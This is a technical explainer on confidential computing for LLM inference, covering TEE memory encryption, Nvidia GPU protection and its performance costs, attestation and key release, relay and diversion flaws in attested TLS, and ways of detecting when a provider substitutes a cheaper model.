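TDX servers can run in a mode that stores a 28-bit checksum, but no counter, with each line of memory. The processor then detects altered ciphertext, but it accepts old ciphertext if an attacker restores the old checksum with it. This is why Intel does not promise that TDX will stop physical replay. SEV-SNP has no such checksum, so altered ciphertext decrypts to garbage.

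The ownership checks stop the host's software from replaying old data, but somebody who controls the memory bus can still feed old data to the processor. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the hardware detects replay, which can be true only of replay by the host's software. An update will not prevent replay over the memory bus on machines already in use, because Intel has indicated that it cannot change their encryption engine through microcode, the low-level code that it can replace on a finished processor.

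### Extending the boundary to the GPU

PCIe, the standard link for plug-in devices, connects the main processor to the GPU. The host can watch and alter traffic on this link. Plug-in devices normally fetch data directly from memory, but a confidential virtual machine blocks them from its private pages because they are untrusted. Nvidia had to find a way for the GPU to work with the virtual machine's data without opening those pages to everyone.

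Gu and colleagues reconstructed Nvidia's solution on the H100. When the virtual machine starts, its GPU driver and the GPU establish a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different channels and directions. To send a patient's record, the driver encrypts it and places it in a *bounce buffer*, memory that the virtual machine shares with the host. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it and writes the plaintext to a *compute protected region* in the GPU's own memory. The model's answer returns the same way.

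These transfers have the replay protection that server memory lacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in the white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the transfers use AES-GCM, a form of AES that takes in a new number with each message and adds a checksum. Sender and receiver both keep count, so if an attacker resends an old message, its number no longer matches the receiver's count and the checksum fails. Replay protection on a link needs only one counter per channel at each end, whereas memory would need one for every cache line.

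Access control continues inside the GPU. Once a compute unit has touched the protected region, the hardware stops it from using memory outside it, and the copy engines encrypt any data that leaves. A firewall also blocks the window through which a host normally reads the GPU's memory and control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register window. The share that returned data fell from 7.94% with protection off to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, with protection on. The researchers could not say whether the positions that remained readable were harmless, because Nvidia does not publish what the registers do.

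They also found that Nvidia had encrypted the contents of the driver's commands to the GPU but left their headers readable. The host can therefore see when the driver sends commands, and it may be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them by editing the queue's position markers.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips beside the GPU chip, so data in the protected region is stored there as plaintext. The stacks share a sealed package with the GPU, so they have no exposed bus to tap, unlike ordinary DRAM. Gu and colleagues treat opening the package as a sophisticated physical attack that is outside the threat model and likely to destroy the chip.

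*OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for confidential inference on the H100, describes the GPU's memory as encrypted, but this appears to be a mistake. It is less clear whether the later Blackwell generation encrypts its memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that Blackwell adds HBM encryption, but the additions that Nvidia's white paper describes concern Blackwell's links to other GPUs and to the main processor.

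| Data path | H100 and H200 (Hopper generation) | B200 and B300 (Blackwell generation) |
|---|---|---|
| Between main processor and GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers or, on hardware that supports it, directly |
| The GPU's own memory | Plaintext behind access control | Access control; encryption uncertain |
| Between GPUs | Plaintext in the multi-GPU mode | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |

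When a model is too large for one GPU, its intermediate results travel over the links between GPUs. On Hopper servers, a mode called Protected PCIe gives one confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them by NVLink, Nvidia's fast link. Nvidia left NVLink traffic unencrypted in this mode to improve performance. Other customers cannot access the links because the whole group belongs to one virtual machine, but someone who tapped the wiring could read the intermediate results.

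Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic with circuits in the link, but the software support came later. A reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, promised the feature for the B200 in an upcoming release, and by June 2026 Asad and Grunseid had it running on eight B200s. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the next step, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, in which the protected area spans 72 GPUs, 36 main processors and their connections.

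A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), may also make the bounce buffer unnecessary. It lets a virtual machine give a checked device access to its private memory, with the PCIe hardware handling encryption. Both the main processor and the GPU must support TDISP, and Asad and Grunseid could not yet use it on their 2026 system.

### Attaching an ordinary GPU

A cloud company might prefer to use the many ordinary GPUs it already owns alongside processors with TDX or SEV-SNP. The virtual machine would then have to pass records and weights to the GPU in plaintext through shared memory, where the host could copy them. The hospital could write a GPU program that decrypts the data on arrival, but without the firewall, the host could still read the key and the decrypted records from the GPU memory the model works from.

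Researchers looked for ways round this before Nvidia offered its own solution, and Gu and colleagues describe several. Graviton (2018) changes the GPU's command processor, but its designers could not modify a real Nvidia chip and had to emulate one. HIX (2019) changes the connection to the GPU but does not address physical attacks on PCIe and GPU memory. SAGE (2023) needs no new hardware because a program in an SGX enclave checks the GPU and establishes trusted code on it. Honeycomb (2023) analyses GPU programs before they run and admits only those that it can show to be safe. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) also describes LITE, which goes further than the H100 by keeping data encrypted even in the GPU's memory and caches.

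Native support is much easier to use because existing GPU programs run unchanged. It also protects the PCIe link, which HIX did not. But customers have to trust a large amount of closed firmware. Gu and colleagues had to work out what the H100's security processors do from patents, driver code and intercepted traffic, and some of Nvidia's statements about which processor does what conflicted.

### What the protection costs

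Reported slowdowns range from almost nothing to more than 60%. Most reports measure either *throughput*, which is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a system produces per second, or the time until the first token appears. The *batch size* is the number of requests the GPU works on together.

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) report the largest slowdown in *ENCLAVEX*, which describes a platform that checks the application as well as the virtual machine around it. The extra check did not slow inference measurably, but the confidential virtual machine and GPU underneath were far slower than the same hardware without protection. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) claims the smallest slowdown, advertising up to 98% of normal performance, although its own results go as low as 92.5%. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, measured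 a system that also tracks where each user's data is on the GPU, so their figures include the overhead of tracking.

| Study | Hardware | Model | Load | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, TDX | Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | Batch 1 to 64, 128 tokens in and out | Throughput: 62.8% falling to 35.0% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, TDX | Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | Batch 1, 32 to 1,024 tokens in | First token: 38.3% falling to 11.2% |
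| *OpenPcc* | One H100, TDX | Llama 3 8B, 16-bit | Batch 1 to 64, 32 to 1,024 tokens in | Median 6.73% for the first token and 3.78% for throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, TDX | Qwen3 8B, 16-bit | 16 to 64 requests at once, standard software | Throughput: 34.4% to 38.9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, TDX | Qwen2.5 72B, compressed | 1 to 32 requests at once, modified software | Throughput: under 1% |
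| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 229B | 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | Throughput: about 3% |
| Nvidia | B300 server, TDX | Qwen3.5 397B, 8-bit | 4 to 256 requests at once | Throughput: 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | Nvidia confidential GPUs | Several | Fully loaded | Throughput: up to 7%, or 10.7% with speculative decoding |

The B after a model's name stands for billions of weights. *Speculative decoding*, in the last row, speeds up a model by using a method that needs less compute to guess several tokens ahead. It also increases traffic between the main processor and the GPU.

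The calculations take about as long as they do without protection, because the GPU works on plaintext. Asad and Grunseid traced the delays to sending data and commands to the GPU. On the B200, large encrypted transfers reached about 10 gigabytes per second, compared with more than 50 without protection. The slower transfers matter mainly when the model loads, because its weights stay on the GPU afterward.

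Small transfers have much lower throughput because each one carries a fixed overhead. At the rates Asad and Grunseid report, moving 4 kilobytes took about 31 microseconds and moving 64 kilobytes took about 35. The link achieved only 0.13 gigabytes per second at 4 kilobytes. Setting up the cipher accounts for 3 to 6 microseconds of each transfer.

Running a language model involves many small exchanges of this kind. For every new token, the main processor sends the GPU many short commands and reads back the result. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. If a step needs *n* commands and normally takes *t* microseconds, protection increases its duration by a fraction of roughly 12*n*/*t*.

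They checked this with Qwen3.5 9B at batch size 8. A step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it. The extra 2.28 milliseconds matches the delay added by about 185 commands, the number the software sends in each step. The step became 50% longer, so the GPU produced a third fewer tokens per second. A larger batch gives the GPU more to do in each step but needs no more commands, so the added delay is a smaller share of the step.

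The formula also helps explain the gap between the results of EnclaveX and OpenPcc, which used models of the same size on closely related GPUs. EnclaveX used an 8-bit model with highly optimised software, while OpenPcc used a 16-bit model with more general software. EnclaveX's setup would make each step faster, so the same fixed delay would be a larger share of the total time. OpenPcc also measured its overhead against an unprotected service that already had gateway delays, which makes its percentages smaller. Neither study tested this explanation.

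OpenPcc's highest overhead was 28.9% on the first token, with the shortest prompt and a batch size of one. *OpenPcc* attributes this mainly to attestation on the first request. But the figure is a median over 50 requests after a warm-up, so a fixed delay on every request seems more likely. Attestation took about two seconds in OpenPcc and 1.2 seconds in the EnclaveX tests, but it happens once per session or every few minutes, not with each question.

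Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from software not designed for protected hardware. One remedy is to record a series of commands and send them together, which Nvidia calls a CUDA graph. In an artificial test by Asad and Grunseid, a protected step took 2.41 times as long as an unprotected one with separate commands, but only 1.04 times as long with a single graph. Reading back each token also causes delay, because the GPU normally starts its next step during the copy but in protected mode it waits. Moving the copy to a separate thread cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. As of mid-2026, serving programs did not yet include this change as standard, so a hospital that rents a confidential GPU and installs ordinary software could still lose more than a third of its throughput.

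Operators also need to plan for the possibility that a protected machine will serve fewer users at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) compared two model sizes and found a fairly steady loss of throughput, but the larger model could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than on an unprotected machine.

When several GPUs work together, encrypting the NVLink traffic between them causes a slowdown that better software cannot remove. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the speed of these links by 10% to 18%, and that a small write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Training slows more than inference because the GPUs exchange data constantly. Training ran 11% to 13% slower in two tests on eight GPUs, and 24% slower in a third that used 8-bit numbers.

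During inference, most of the exchange happens while the model reads the prompt. MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its throughput with 256-token answers but only 1.1% with 2,048-token answers, because a longer answer spreads the slowdown from reading the prompt over more output. A hospital that submits long records and wants short diagnoses would lose a larger share of its throughput. In a test with 256-token answers on four GPUs, the loss rose from 9.0% for records of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% for about 32,000.

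The hospital's provider can avoid much of this by dividing the work among its GPUs differently. In that test, pairs of GPUs shared the part of the model that relates the words of a record to one another, so they had to exchange results at every layer. Asad and Grunseid also ran the larger Qwen3.5 397B on eight GPUs, with each GPU handling this part alone for its own requests. With this setup, the loss fell as the records grew, from 11.1% at 4,000 tokens to 1.9% at 32,000.

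## How does code measurement tell a distant party what is running?

Encrypted memory and access control protect whatever program the cloud company loads, so the hospital has to find out which program that is before sending any records. It relies on the attestation report's *measurement*, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration that the machine loaded.

### Hashing each component before it runs

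A confidential virtual machine starts in stages. Its firmware runs first and loads the kernel, and the kernel starts the program that serves the model. In a *measured launch*, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and adds the hash to a register that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only *extend* the register, by this rule:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of component)

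H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. TDX uses SHA-384, so the register stays at 384 bits no matter how many components the machine loads.

As a simplified example, suppose that hashes have only two digits and the register starts at 0. H multiplies the old value by 7, adds the component's hash and keeps the last two digits. The approved firmware has the hash 31, the kernel 58 and the model server 12. The register holds 31 after the firmware and 75 after the kernel, because 7 × 31 + 58 = 275.

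| Launch | After the first component | After the second | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved: 31, 58, 12 | 31 | 75 | 37 |
| Altered kernel: 31, 59, 12 | 31 | 76 | 44 |
| Kernel and server swapped: 31, 12, 58 | 31 | 29 | 61 |

Altering one component changes the final value, and so does loading the same three components in another order. Plain addition would miss the swap.

This toy rule is easy to cheat. Someone who has altered the kernel could look for a model server whose hash is 5, which would bring the register back to 37 (7 × 76 + 5 = 537). With SHA-384, nobody knows a practical way to do this.

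An altered kernel could load a model server that logs records but add the approved server's hash to the register. The kernel's own hash would still reveal the alteration, because the firmware added it before the kernel ran. Altered firmware could similarly record a false hash for the kernel, so the TDX module hashes the firmware from outside the virtual machine. The processor loads only a TDX module that Intel has signed.

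A wrong final value doesn't show which component changed, so the machine usually also sends an event log listing each component and its hash. The verifier recomputes the value from the log and compares it with the signed register. The log doesn't need its own signature because a false entry would produce a different value.

The *reference value* is the measurement a verifier expects from approved software. The developer computes it by applying the same measurement rule to the files it has approved. The hospital can compute it too if it can recreate those files from source code through a reproducible build. Otherwise it has to accept the developer's figure. Anything the launch process leaves out of the hash can change without affecting the measurement.

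### Reading an attestation report

Intel's attestation report for a TDX virtual machine, also known as a quote, has these main fields:

| Field | Content | What the hospital checks |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement (MRTD) | Hash of the memory the virtual machine starts with, normally its firmware | It equals the reference value |
| Runtime measurements (RTMR 0 to 3) | Four registers that software extends. Three normally cover firmware settings, the kernel, and the kernel's options and start-up files, and the fourth is free for applications | They equal the reference values, or match a log of approved components |
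| Firmware version | Version numbers of the processor's security firmware and the TDX module | It includes the fixes for known flaws |
| Debug flag | Whether the host may inspect the virtual machine | It is off |
| Caller-supplied data | 64 bytes that the program inside the TEE chooses | They match a value the hospital can compute itself |
| Signature | A signature over all the other fields, with certificates | The certificates lead to Intel's root key |

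In debug mode, the host can read the virtual machine's memory, but the code has the same measured hash as in normal operation. A verifier that compared only hashes would therefore accept a machine whose memory is not secret from the host.

Firmware versions call for more judgement. Intel publishes a list that translates version numbers into a status, such as up to date or out of date. The client in *OpenPcc* accepts machines whether they are up to date, need extra protection in software, or are out of date. This is convenient for a research prototype, but it lets a server with a known, unrepaired flaw pass. A hospital should probably be stricter, even if that means it can't use some servers until the cloud company installs a new security fix.

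The client's checks in OpenPcc may be too narrow. The security analysis relies on the client to reject an altered kernel, but the implementation's list of checks includes only the launch measurement, which holds the hash of the firmware, and not the runtime registers. If this list is complete, the client would accept approved firmware that had loaded a different kernel.

The program can put its own message in the report's 64-byte caller-supplied field. The hardware signs this field along with the rest of the report but does not interpret it. Most of the protocols for releasing keys and sending prompts depend on what the program puts there.

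### From the report to the chip maker's root key

On a TDX machine, a report passes through several hands before a distant party can verify it:

1. The program in the virtual machine chooses its 64 bytes and asks the TDX module for a report. The processor adds a checksum computed with a secret key that never leaves it, so only the same processor can check this version.
2. Intel's *quoting enclave*, a small program in an SGX enclave on the same machine, has the processor check the report and then signs it with an attestation key.
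3. A second key, the machine's provisioning certification key (PCK), signs a statement that the attestation key belongs to a genuine quoting enclave.
4. An Intel certificate states that the PCK belongs to a genuine Intel machine. An intermediate Intel authority signs this certificate, and Intel's root key signs the certificate of the intermediate authority.

The hospital checks the signatures in the opposite direction, starting from Intel's root public key, which it must already have. It also checks Intel's lists of revoked certificates. Everything else it needs arrives with the report or comes from Intel in signed form. The chain is trustworthy only if its keys stay secret, and CyberInsider reports that the TEE.fail researchers extracted keys including the PCK.

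AMD's chain is shorter, because the security processor on the chip signs the report itself. *TLS and TEEs*, a technical account of the confidential computing platform Cocos AI by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, traces the chain from the chip's key (VCEK) through an intermediate AMD key (ASK) to AMD's root key (ARK). AMD derives the VCEK from secrets in the chip and from the firmware version. A machine rolled back to old firmware therefore signs with a different key, and that key's certificate lists the old version. AMD's report has no runtime registers, so Cocos AI can add measurements from a TPM.

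The hospital can leave some of this checking to a separate verifier. In what Miladinovic and colleagues call the *passport* model, the machine sends its report to a verifier and receives a signed result, which it shows to the hospital. In the *background-check* model, the hospital receives the report and passes it to a verifier of its choice. Cocos AI uses the background-check model, with the verifier running on the client's own computer. OpenPcc is closer to the passport model, because its server sends the evidence to an Intel online service and forwards the signed result to the client. This saves the client work, but the client then relies on Intel to run the checking service properly as well as to make sound processors.

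### Releasing the key to the weights

The encrypted weights sit in the cloud company's storage, and the developer keeps their key, *K*, in its own key service. When the model server starts inside a TEE, it has to earn *K*:

1. The server contacts the key service, which replies with a *nonce*, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The server creates a key pair inside protected memory. The private key stays there.
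3. It computes SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key) and asks the hardware for a report with this value in the caller-supplied field. The hash is 64 bytes long, so it fits exactly.
4. The server sends the report and the public key to the key service. The service recomputes the hash and compares it with the field. It then checks the signature and certificates, the firmware version, the debug flag and the measurements.
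5. If every check passes, the key service encrypts *K* with the public key and sends it.
6. The server decrypts *K* with its private key, fetches the weights and decrypts them in protected memory.

The nonce provides *freshness*, proof that the report is current. Without it, the cloud company could present a report from last year, when the machine still ran approved software. If the report did not include the public key, the company could forward a genuine report from the TEE alongside its own public key, and the key service would encrypt *K* to the company. *OpenPcc* points out that an ordinary certificate for the public key would also prevent this, but the client would then have to trust the certificate's issuer.

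Deciding what to measure is harder when one virtual machine runs many programs. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a post by Confidential AI, which sells confidential hosting, gives an example from Kubernetes, software that starts and manages packaged programs, or *containers*, across many machines. The company puts a whole Kubernetes machine inside one TEE. The launch measurement covers the software that starts containers but not the containers, because nobody knows at launch which ones will run. Different containers on the machine therefore have the same measurement. If the key service checked only that measurement, any container could obtain the key meant for another.

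The measured software on the machine has to identify each container and add its identity to the evidence. It must not copy the identity from the Kubernetes control system, because the operator runs that system and could use it to mislabel a container. In Confidential AI's design, the key depends on both the container's code and the options it starts with. Including the options is sensible because an option that turns on logging can expose every record without changing the code.

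### Sending the patient's record

The hospital protects its records with the same exchange, but its own software sends the nonce and checks the report against the hospital's list of approved programs.

In OpenPcc, the server creates its key pair when it starts and keeps it until the next restart. Once the client has accepted the server's public key, each side combines its own private key with the other's public key to derive the same secret, a method known as Diffie–Hellman. They use this secret to encrypt the prompt and the answer. A gateway passes the messages along but can read only the server's address.

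OpenPcc gives the client a weaker form of freshness than the exchange with the key service does. The nonce in its evidence comes from Intel's service rather than the client, and the gateway stores each signed result so that many clients can use it. A client therefore knows only that the result has not passed its expiry time, which OpenPcc sets at about five minutes. Most hospitals could accept that, since breaking into a running server does not change its launch measurement, and so even a new result would not reveal the attack.

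### Tying the GPU to the same session

The main processor cannot measure the GPU's firmware, so a confidential GPU produces its own report. An Nvidia H100 signs this report with a key that Nvidia placed in the chip and certified. The verifier then compares the firmware measurements in the report with values that Nvidia publishes. OpenPcc's client also requires the GPU to be the right model, with secure boot on and the debug interface off.

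Two valid reports do not prove that the two devices are working together. The cloud company could run the approved virtual machine with an ordinary GPU, obtain a report from an H100 in another rack, and send the hospital both reports. Putting the same nonce in both reports would not reveal this, because the company could pass the nonce to both devices.

The software inside the virtual machine has to close this gap. When the GPU driver sets up its encrypted session, it can check that the device at the other end holds a key that Nvidia certified, and the software can refuse to send data to any other device. The hospital cannot observe this, but the main processor's report shows which driver and checking program the virtual machine loaded. If the hospital has approved both, it can infer that the GPU in the evidence is the GPU in use.

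In OpenPcc, software in the virtual machine collects both reports, and Intel's service covers them with one signature. Nobody can then swap one of the reports afterwards. But the service cannot tell where the GPU's report came from, so an altered program could still submit one from another rack. This is another reason to check the kernel and the application as well as the firmware. A stricter design would also put the GPU's report into the caller-supplied field of the main processor's report:

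SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key ‖ hash of GPU report)

Anyone who later examines the two reports can then see that the virtual machine itself paired them.

### What a valid report proves

When all the checks pass, the hospital knows that hardware holding a genuine key recorded these measurements, and that software inside the TEE supplied the public key. It does not know whether the software is trustworthy, because a program that copies every record would also pass if the hospital had approved it.

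An attestation report describes what the machine loaded and may not capture what happens afterward. Suppose an intruder exploits a bug in the model server an hour after launch and runs commands inside the TEE. The launch measurement stays the same, and a new report will look like the old one. Asking for reports more often helps only if software records the intruder's changes in a runtime register.

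A valid report is not automatically tied to a particular network connection either. The link depends on what the program puts in the caller-supplied field, and in 2026 researchers showed that several products had made this link too weak.

### Diversion attacks on attested TLS

Most secure connections on the internet use Transport Layer Security (TLS). A connection begins with a *handshake*, in which the client and the server pick secret numbers *x* and *y* and send each other the public values *g*ˣ and *g*ʸ. Both can then compute *g*ˣʸ, which an eavesdropper cannot, and they derive the connection's encryption keys from it. The server also signs the handshake with a separate private key, and a certificate normally shows whose key that is. *Attested TLS* adds an attestation report to the connection, so the hospital can check the program while connecting.

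*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two such protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard. In both, the attestation report replaces the ordinary certificate, so the client checks which software the server runs but no longer checks whose server it is. An attacker on the network can therefore redirect the connection to any TEE that runs the same software, which is called a *diversion attack*.

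Diversion does harm only if the other TEE is compromised. Suppose the hospital's program is public, and a criminal runs a copy in a garage, on a genuine processor with a recording device on the memory bus. The hospital's software would accept that server's report and send it patient records. Sardar and colleagues warn that an attacker could use one compromised TEE anywhere to break every attested TLS connection.

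The remedy for diversion is to also check the identity of the machine or its owner. A related draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, attributes diversion to evidence that lacks a unique hardware identifier. AMD's report can include a chip number, and Cocos AI's policy file has a field for it, but the hospital would still need a trustworthy list of the chips in its provider's data centres. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation sign evidence that a machine belongs to it. A diverted connection could then reach only machines held by an organisation that the hospital trusts to keep physical attackers out.

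### Seven ways to bind a report, and a relay attack on all of them

In a *relay attack*, the hospital receives a genuine report from the right TEE, but an attacker holds the other end of the hospital's connection. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) studied protocols that create the report during the handshake. They tested seven ways of using the caller-supplied field to bind the report to the connection. Using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, they found relay attacks on all seven.

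| Content of the caller-supplied field | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| 1. The random number that every TLS client sends | |
| 2. A separate nonce for attestation | |
| 3. The *early exporter*, a value that TLS derives at the start of the handshake | |
| 4. The server's public key | |
| 5. Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| 6. Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated design |
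| 7. Attestation nonce, early exporter and public key | An earlier draft of the proposed internet standard |

According to Miladinovic and colleagues, Meta's system for running WhatsApp's AI features originally used the first method, and the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed it without finding the relay attack. The review did not use formal methods such as ProVerif.

A nonce alone does not tie the report to a key, so an attacker can pass it to the real TEE and present the resulting report as its own. Adding the early exporter helps little, because an eavesdropper can compute it from the client's opening message in the handshakes the researchers modelled. A public key is much better, but that key signs the handshake, and the encryption keys come from *g*ˣʸ, which the report does not include.

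An attacker who has stolen the TEE's private signing key can impersonate the TEE. The hospital sends its nonce, and the attacker forwards it to the real TEE, which returns a correct report. The attacker passes the report to the hospital but chooses its own *y* and signs the handshake with the stolen key. The nonce, the public key and the measurements match, so the hospital encrypts its records with keys it shares with the attacker.

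### How serious the flaw is

The public catalogue of software flaws lists the Cocos AI case as CVE-2026-33697. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both AMD and Intel hardware. No patch existed when the record appeared in March 2026. The attacker must first extract the private key through physical access, a side channel, or a flaw in how the processor runs instructions ahead of time. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the severity 7.5 out of 10, for an attack that requires local access and has high complexity.

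The Cocos AI developers accepted the finding but argue that the protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE. Their system makes a new key for every connection, so a thief would normally have to extract it while the hospital's software was waiting for the handshake to finish. Sardar and colleagues reply that a faulty random number generator could make keys predictable, so an attacker might not need to steal them. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which sometimes returned values that were not random enough while signalling success. They do not claim that this flaw broke any attested TLS product.

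The draft also compares the score of 7.5 with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several attacks on TEE hardware and firmware, and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. This comparison is somewhat misleading because a relay attacker needs a stolen or predictable key, and attacking the TEE is the obvious way to get one. The draft's list of fourteen published entries also makes the problem look broader than it is. Three entries describe the same Cocos AI flaw in different catalogues, and one of the most severe entries is a different kind of mistake, in which Contrast's policies failed to detect image substitutions.

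Even so, the finding matters for the hospital because it wanted attestation to give it more protection than an ordinary TLS connection. Ordinary TLS fails if somebody steals the server's private key, and the seven methods add no protection against that theft.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its code in July 2026, and the earlier standards draft was withdrawn the next day. In September, Privasys, another affected vendor, switched to performing attestation after the handshake. The researchers listed Contrast and Meta's system as still vulnerable that month.

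### Binding the report after the handshake

After the handshake, both ends can compute another exporter value, this time from the secrets of the finished connection. The TEE puts that value into the caller-supplied field of its report. A relay attacker has one connection to the hospital and another to the TEE, and the two have different exporter values. The report contains the value for the attacker's connection to the TEE, so the hospital's check fails even if the attacker has the signing key. A report made during the handshake cannot provide this protection, because the server sends it before the final encryption keys exist.

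Attestation after the handshake requires an extra exchange of messages. The connection opens before the check is complete, so the hospital's software must hold back the records until then. In an earlier conference abstract, Sardar recommended attestation during the handshake for its low latency and its formal verification. Sardar now promotes the later check and presented slides on a protocol for it in March 2026 (Usama and Tiru, 2026).

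*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, a system that puts a hash of the server's public value *g*ʸ into the evidence. A relay attacker who substitutes a different value fails the check. Software in the virtual machine first confirms that *g*ʸ came from a connection on that machine. An attacker could still succeed by stealing *y*, but anyone who has *y* can read that connection anyway.

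In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) objects to headlines that declared confidential computing broken, arguing that the flaw is in one way of building a protocol and that the hardware and signed evidence still work as intended. This seems right. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells an alternative that verifies each TEE, gives it a shared secret, and builds the connection from that secret. The design keeps out machines that cannot pass attestation, but Van Lare's claim that it makes diversion impossible goes too far. The garage server runs approved software on a genuine processor, so it would pass attestation and receive the secret unless the service that hands out secrets also checks whose machine it is.

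*TEE Anchor* argues that signed proof of custody stops relay attacks as well as diversion, because the attacker cannot reach the machine to steal its key. This argument covers only theft that requires physical access, but NVD's record also lists side channels and processor flaws, which an attacker may be able to exploit from software.

The IETF's SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) working group is trying to agree on a standard, but its members disagree about both the evidence and the design. Rosomakho (2026), a co-chair writing as an individual, told Sardar in January that an earlier draft stated a few conclusions more strongly than its text supported. The researchers have also proposed a repair that keeps attestation inside the handshake by changing the message that carries the server's signature. This would tie the report to the keys that protect the handshake, but not to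 the later keys that protect the records. SEAT may be unable to adopt the repair, because an IETF charter text rules out changes to existing TLS messages.

Progress has been slow. IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* reports that only seven of 26 poll respondents at a March 2026 meeting had read the latest draft for attestation during the handshake. By late September, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* listed one adopted document, on goals and use cases. The drafts for attestation during and after the handshake were still proposals.

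## How can a TEE show which model produced an answer?

The hospital can now check which program runs inside the TEE and send records to it over a protected connection, but it still does not know which model produced the diagnosis. A developer that charges for a model with 405 billion weights could instead use a 70-billion-weight model from the same family, which needs far fewer GPUs. This is *model substitution*, serving a different or cheaper model than the one advertised. The substitute may also be a *quantised* copy of the right model, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) add in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider may switch models for an innocent reason, such as a sudden rush of requests, but a hospital that isn't told about the switch still doesn't know which model it is using.

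### Judging a model by its answers

Some unofficial resellers do seem to substitute models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 access points at three "shadow APIs", which resell well-known models without documenting where they get them. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those typical of known models, and three more deviated substantially. On the medical questions of the MedQA benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A failed fingerprint test is evidence of a swap but not proof. Shadow APIs are also hardly typical sellers, since individuals with no verifiable identity run 15 of the 17 that the study found.

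Cai and colleagues tried the tests available to a customer who can only send prompts and read the replies. Most of their experiments involved quantised copies of models.

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Train a second model to tell the original's answers from the copy's | 49% to 52% correct, where guessing gives 50% |
| Asking the model | "Who are you?" | It names its family and developer. Questions about size or quantisation succeed less than 5% of the time |
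| Statistical comparison | Compare a sample of answers, token by token, with answers from the genuine model | No better than chance once the provider mixes genuine and substitute answers, with a fifth from the substitute |
| Benchmark | Compare exam scores | Llama 3 70B scores 78.17% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its quantised copy 77.84% |
| Exact match | Turn off randomness and compare with a local copy | No exact match in 100 prompts, probably because of differences in GPU arithmetic and software |
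| Token probabilities | Compare the probability that each model gives its tokens | The most sensitive test, but results vary with hardware and software, and many providers withhold the numbers |

A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no test of this kind reliably detects a provider determined to cheat.

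Later tests are considerably better. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run each answer through their own copy of the advertised model and measure how surprising that model finds it. The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens score high. The score of a whole answer is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token *t*, Hₜ is the surprisal the model would produce on average at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. If an answer's surprisal adds up to 9 more than expected and the variances add up to 4, the answer scores 4.5.

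An honest provider may use a different *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and this shifts the scores of all its answers together. The method therefore picks the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero and counts the answers that still score above 3. If the count in 200 answers exceeds a threshold of five to eight, depending on the model and the type of request, it is evidence of a swap.

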